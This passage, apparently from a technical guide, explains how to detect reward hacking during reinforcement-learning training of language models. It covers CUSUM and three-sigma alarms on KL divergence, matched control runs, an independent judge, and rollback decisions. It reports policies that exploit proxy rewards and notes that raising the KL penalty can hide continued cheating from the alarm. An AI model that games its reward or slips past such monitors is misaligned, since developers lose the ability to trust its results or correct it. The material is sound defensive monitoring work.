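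A CUSUM test detects any lasting change, including the changes successful training produces, so it works best on a quantity that should stay constant in a healthy run. A developer can get such a quantity by training a second model with the same starting model, prompts and settings, but with a reward the developer trusts, such as a complete set of tests. The difference between the two runs' divergences from the reference model should stay near zero if the original run's reward is sound.

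The table shows how the rules would respond if the divergence stayed flat for 100 steps and then rose by 0.1 sigma per step. It leaves out noise in individual readings.

| Rule | Alarm after the rise begins | False alarm if a healthy run rises equally? |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling three-sigma test | Never, peaks at about 2 sigma | No |
| Frozen three-sigma test | 31 steps | Yes |
| CUSUM with a frozen baseline | 15 steps | Yes |
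| CUSUM on the difference from a matched run | Depends on the matched run | No |

The matched run is the best of these rules in principle, because it is the only one that measures how much drift the task itself requires. It also takes the most resources, and a single run isn't enough because repeated runs differ. Even if a developer estimates the normal spread from five matched runs, the estimate is rough enough that a three-sigma test has a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 40 per reading instead of 1 in 740. The trusted reward may also take a lot of time or resources to compute, which is often why the developer used a proxy. A short matched run can still be practical, and Li and colleagues used the same idea in their trial runs.

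A rule based on average divergence will not catch a change that affects only a few responses. Microsoft (2026) reports in an engineering post that during long training runs with tools, the reward, loss and mean KL could all look stable while rare but catastrophic behavior grew. Its engineers now track percentiles as well as averages, and separate the text before a tool call from the text after it. This makes rare changes easier to see but creates more signals to test, so each one needs a stricter threshold.

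### What to do after an alarm

The first step is to rule out a measurement fault, because that is quick and requires no judgment about the policy. The developer can rescore the stored responses and repeat the earlier checks for mismatched settings, a faulty rollout engine, a changed reference model and a shift in response length. If the reading returns to normal, the run can continue.

If the drift is real, the next step is to read the samples that changed most. A sudden spike often comes from one unusual batch, so von Csefalvay recommends investigating that batch. Twinkle's *GRPOMetric* can record the tokens with the highest divergence at each step, though a developer should check which older model it compares against. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* found that the signed log-ratio is a better guide than divergence. Reading a few random high-reward responses as well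 helps catch exploits that barely change the probabilities.

Reading responses can reveal an obvious exploit, but it can't show how much quality has changed overall. To measure that, the developer needs a judge that played no part in the reward, such as a complete test suite, a separately trained reward model or people who don't know which checkpoint wrote each response. The developer should use it to compare the current checkpoint with one from before the alarm on the same prompts. About 400 independent responses from each checkpoint give an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant fall if the success rate has dropped from 60% to 50%. Detecting a 5-point fall takes about four times as many.

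The judge makes the alarm much more useful. Suppose the judge also catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones, and its errors are independent of the alarm's. If the judge also flags a run that set off the alarm, the chance that the run is bad rises from 33% to 69%. If the judge finds no problem, the chance falls to 6%. That result is much less reassuring if the judge shares the reward's flaw.

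The developer then has three options:

- Continue if the samples look sound and the judge finds no decline. The developer should record the false alarm, since a record of alarms in clean runs is what the next threshold should be based on.
- Roll back if quality has fallen or cheating has spread, but an earlier checkpoint is still good. The reward needs repair before training resumes, because the policy could otherwise find the same exploit again.
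- Stop if no good checkpoint remains, or if nobody can repair the reward.

Some published advice is to act sooner. *KL divergence explosion* recommends immediately lowering the learning rate or raising the KL penalty, and considering a return to an earlier checkpoint. For a collapse in entropy, rlwatch's *Playbook* says that cutting the learning rate by a factor of 5 to 10 is the right fix 90% of the time. These measures make sense when the optimization has become unstable, but they don't fix a reward that the model can earn by cheating. When Li and colleagues reduced the weight of an exploitable reward for Qwen3-1.7B, the exploitation came later, but at every weight they tried, almost all answers ended up exploiting the reward.

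Raising the penalty also lowers the divergence, which can stop the alarm while the cheating continues. After any such change, the developer should use the independent judge to decide whether the run has recovered.

After a false alarm, a developer may want to let the policy move further by making the current checkpoint the new reference model for the penalty. In theory, k rounds of training with resets have the same best policy as one round with the penalty divided by k. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), resets led to significantly higher true reward than a single round, which this theory doesn't explain. Training stagnated after the reset in *ARMOR*, but over-optimization was already emerging in that run. A reset is therefore safer after the judge has cleared the checkpoint.
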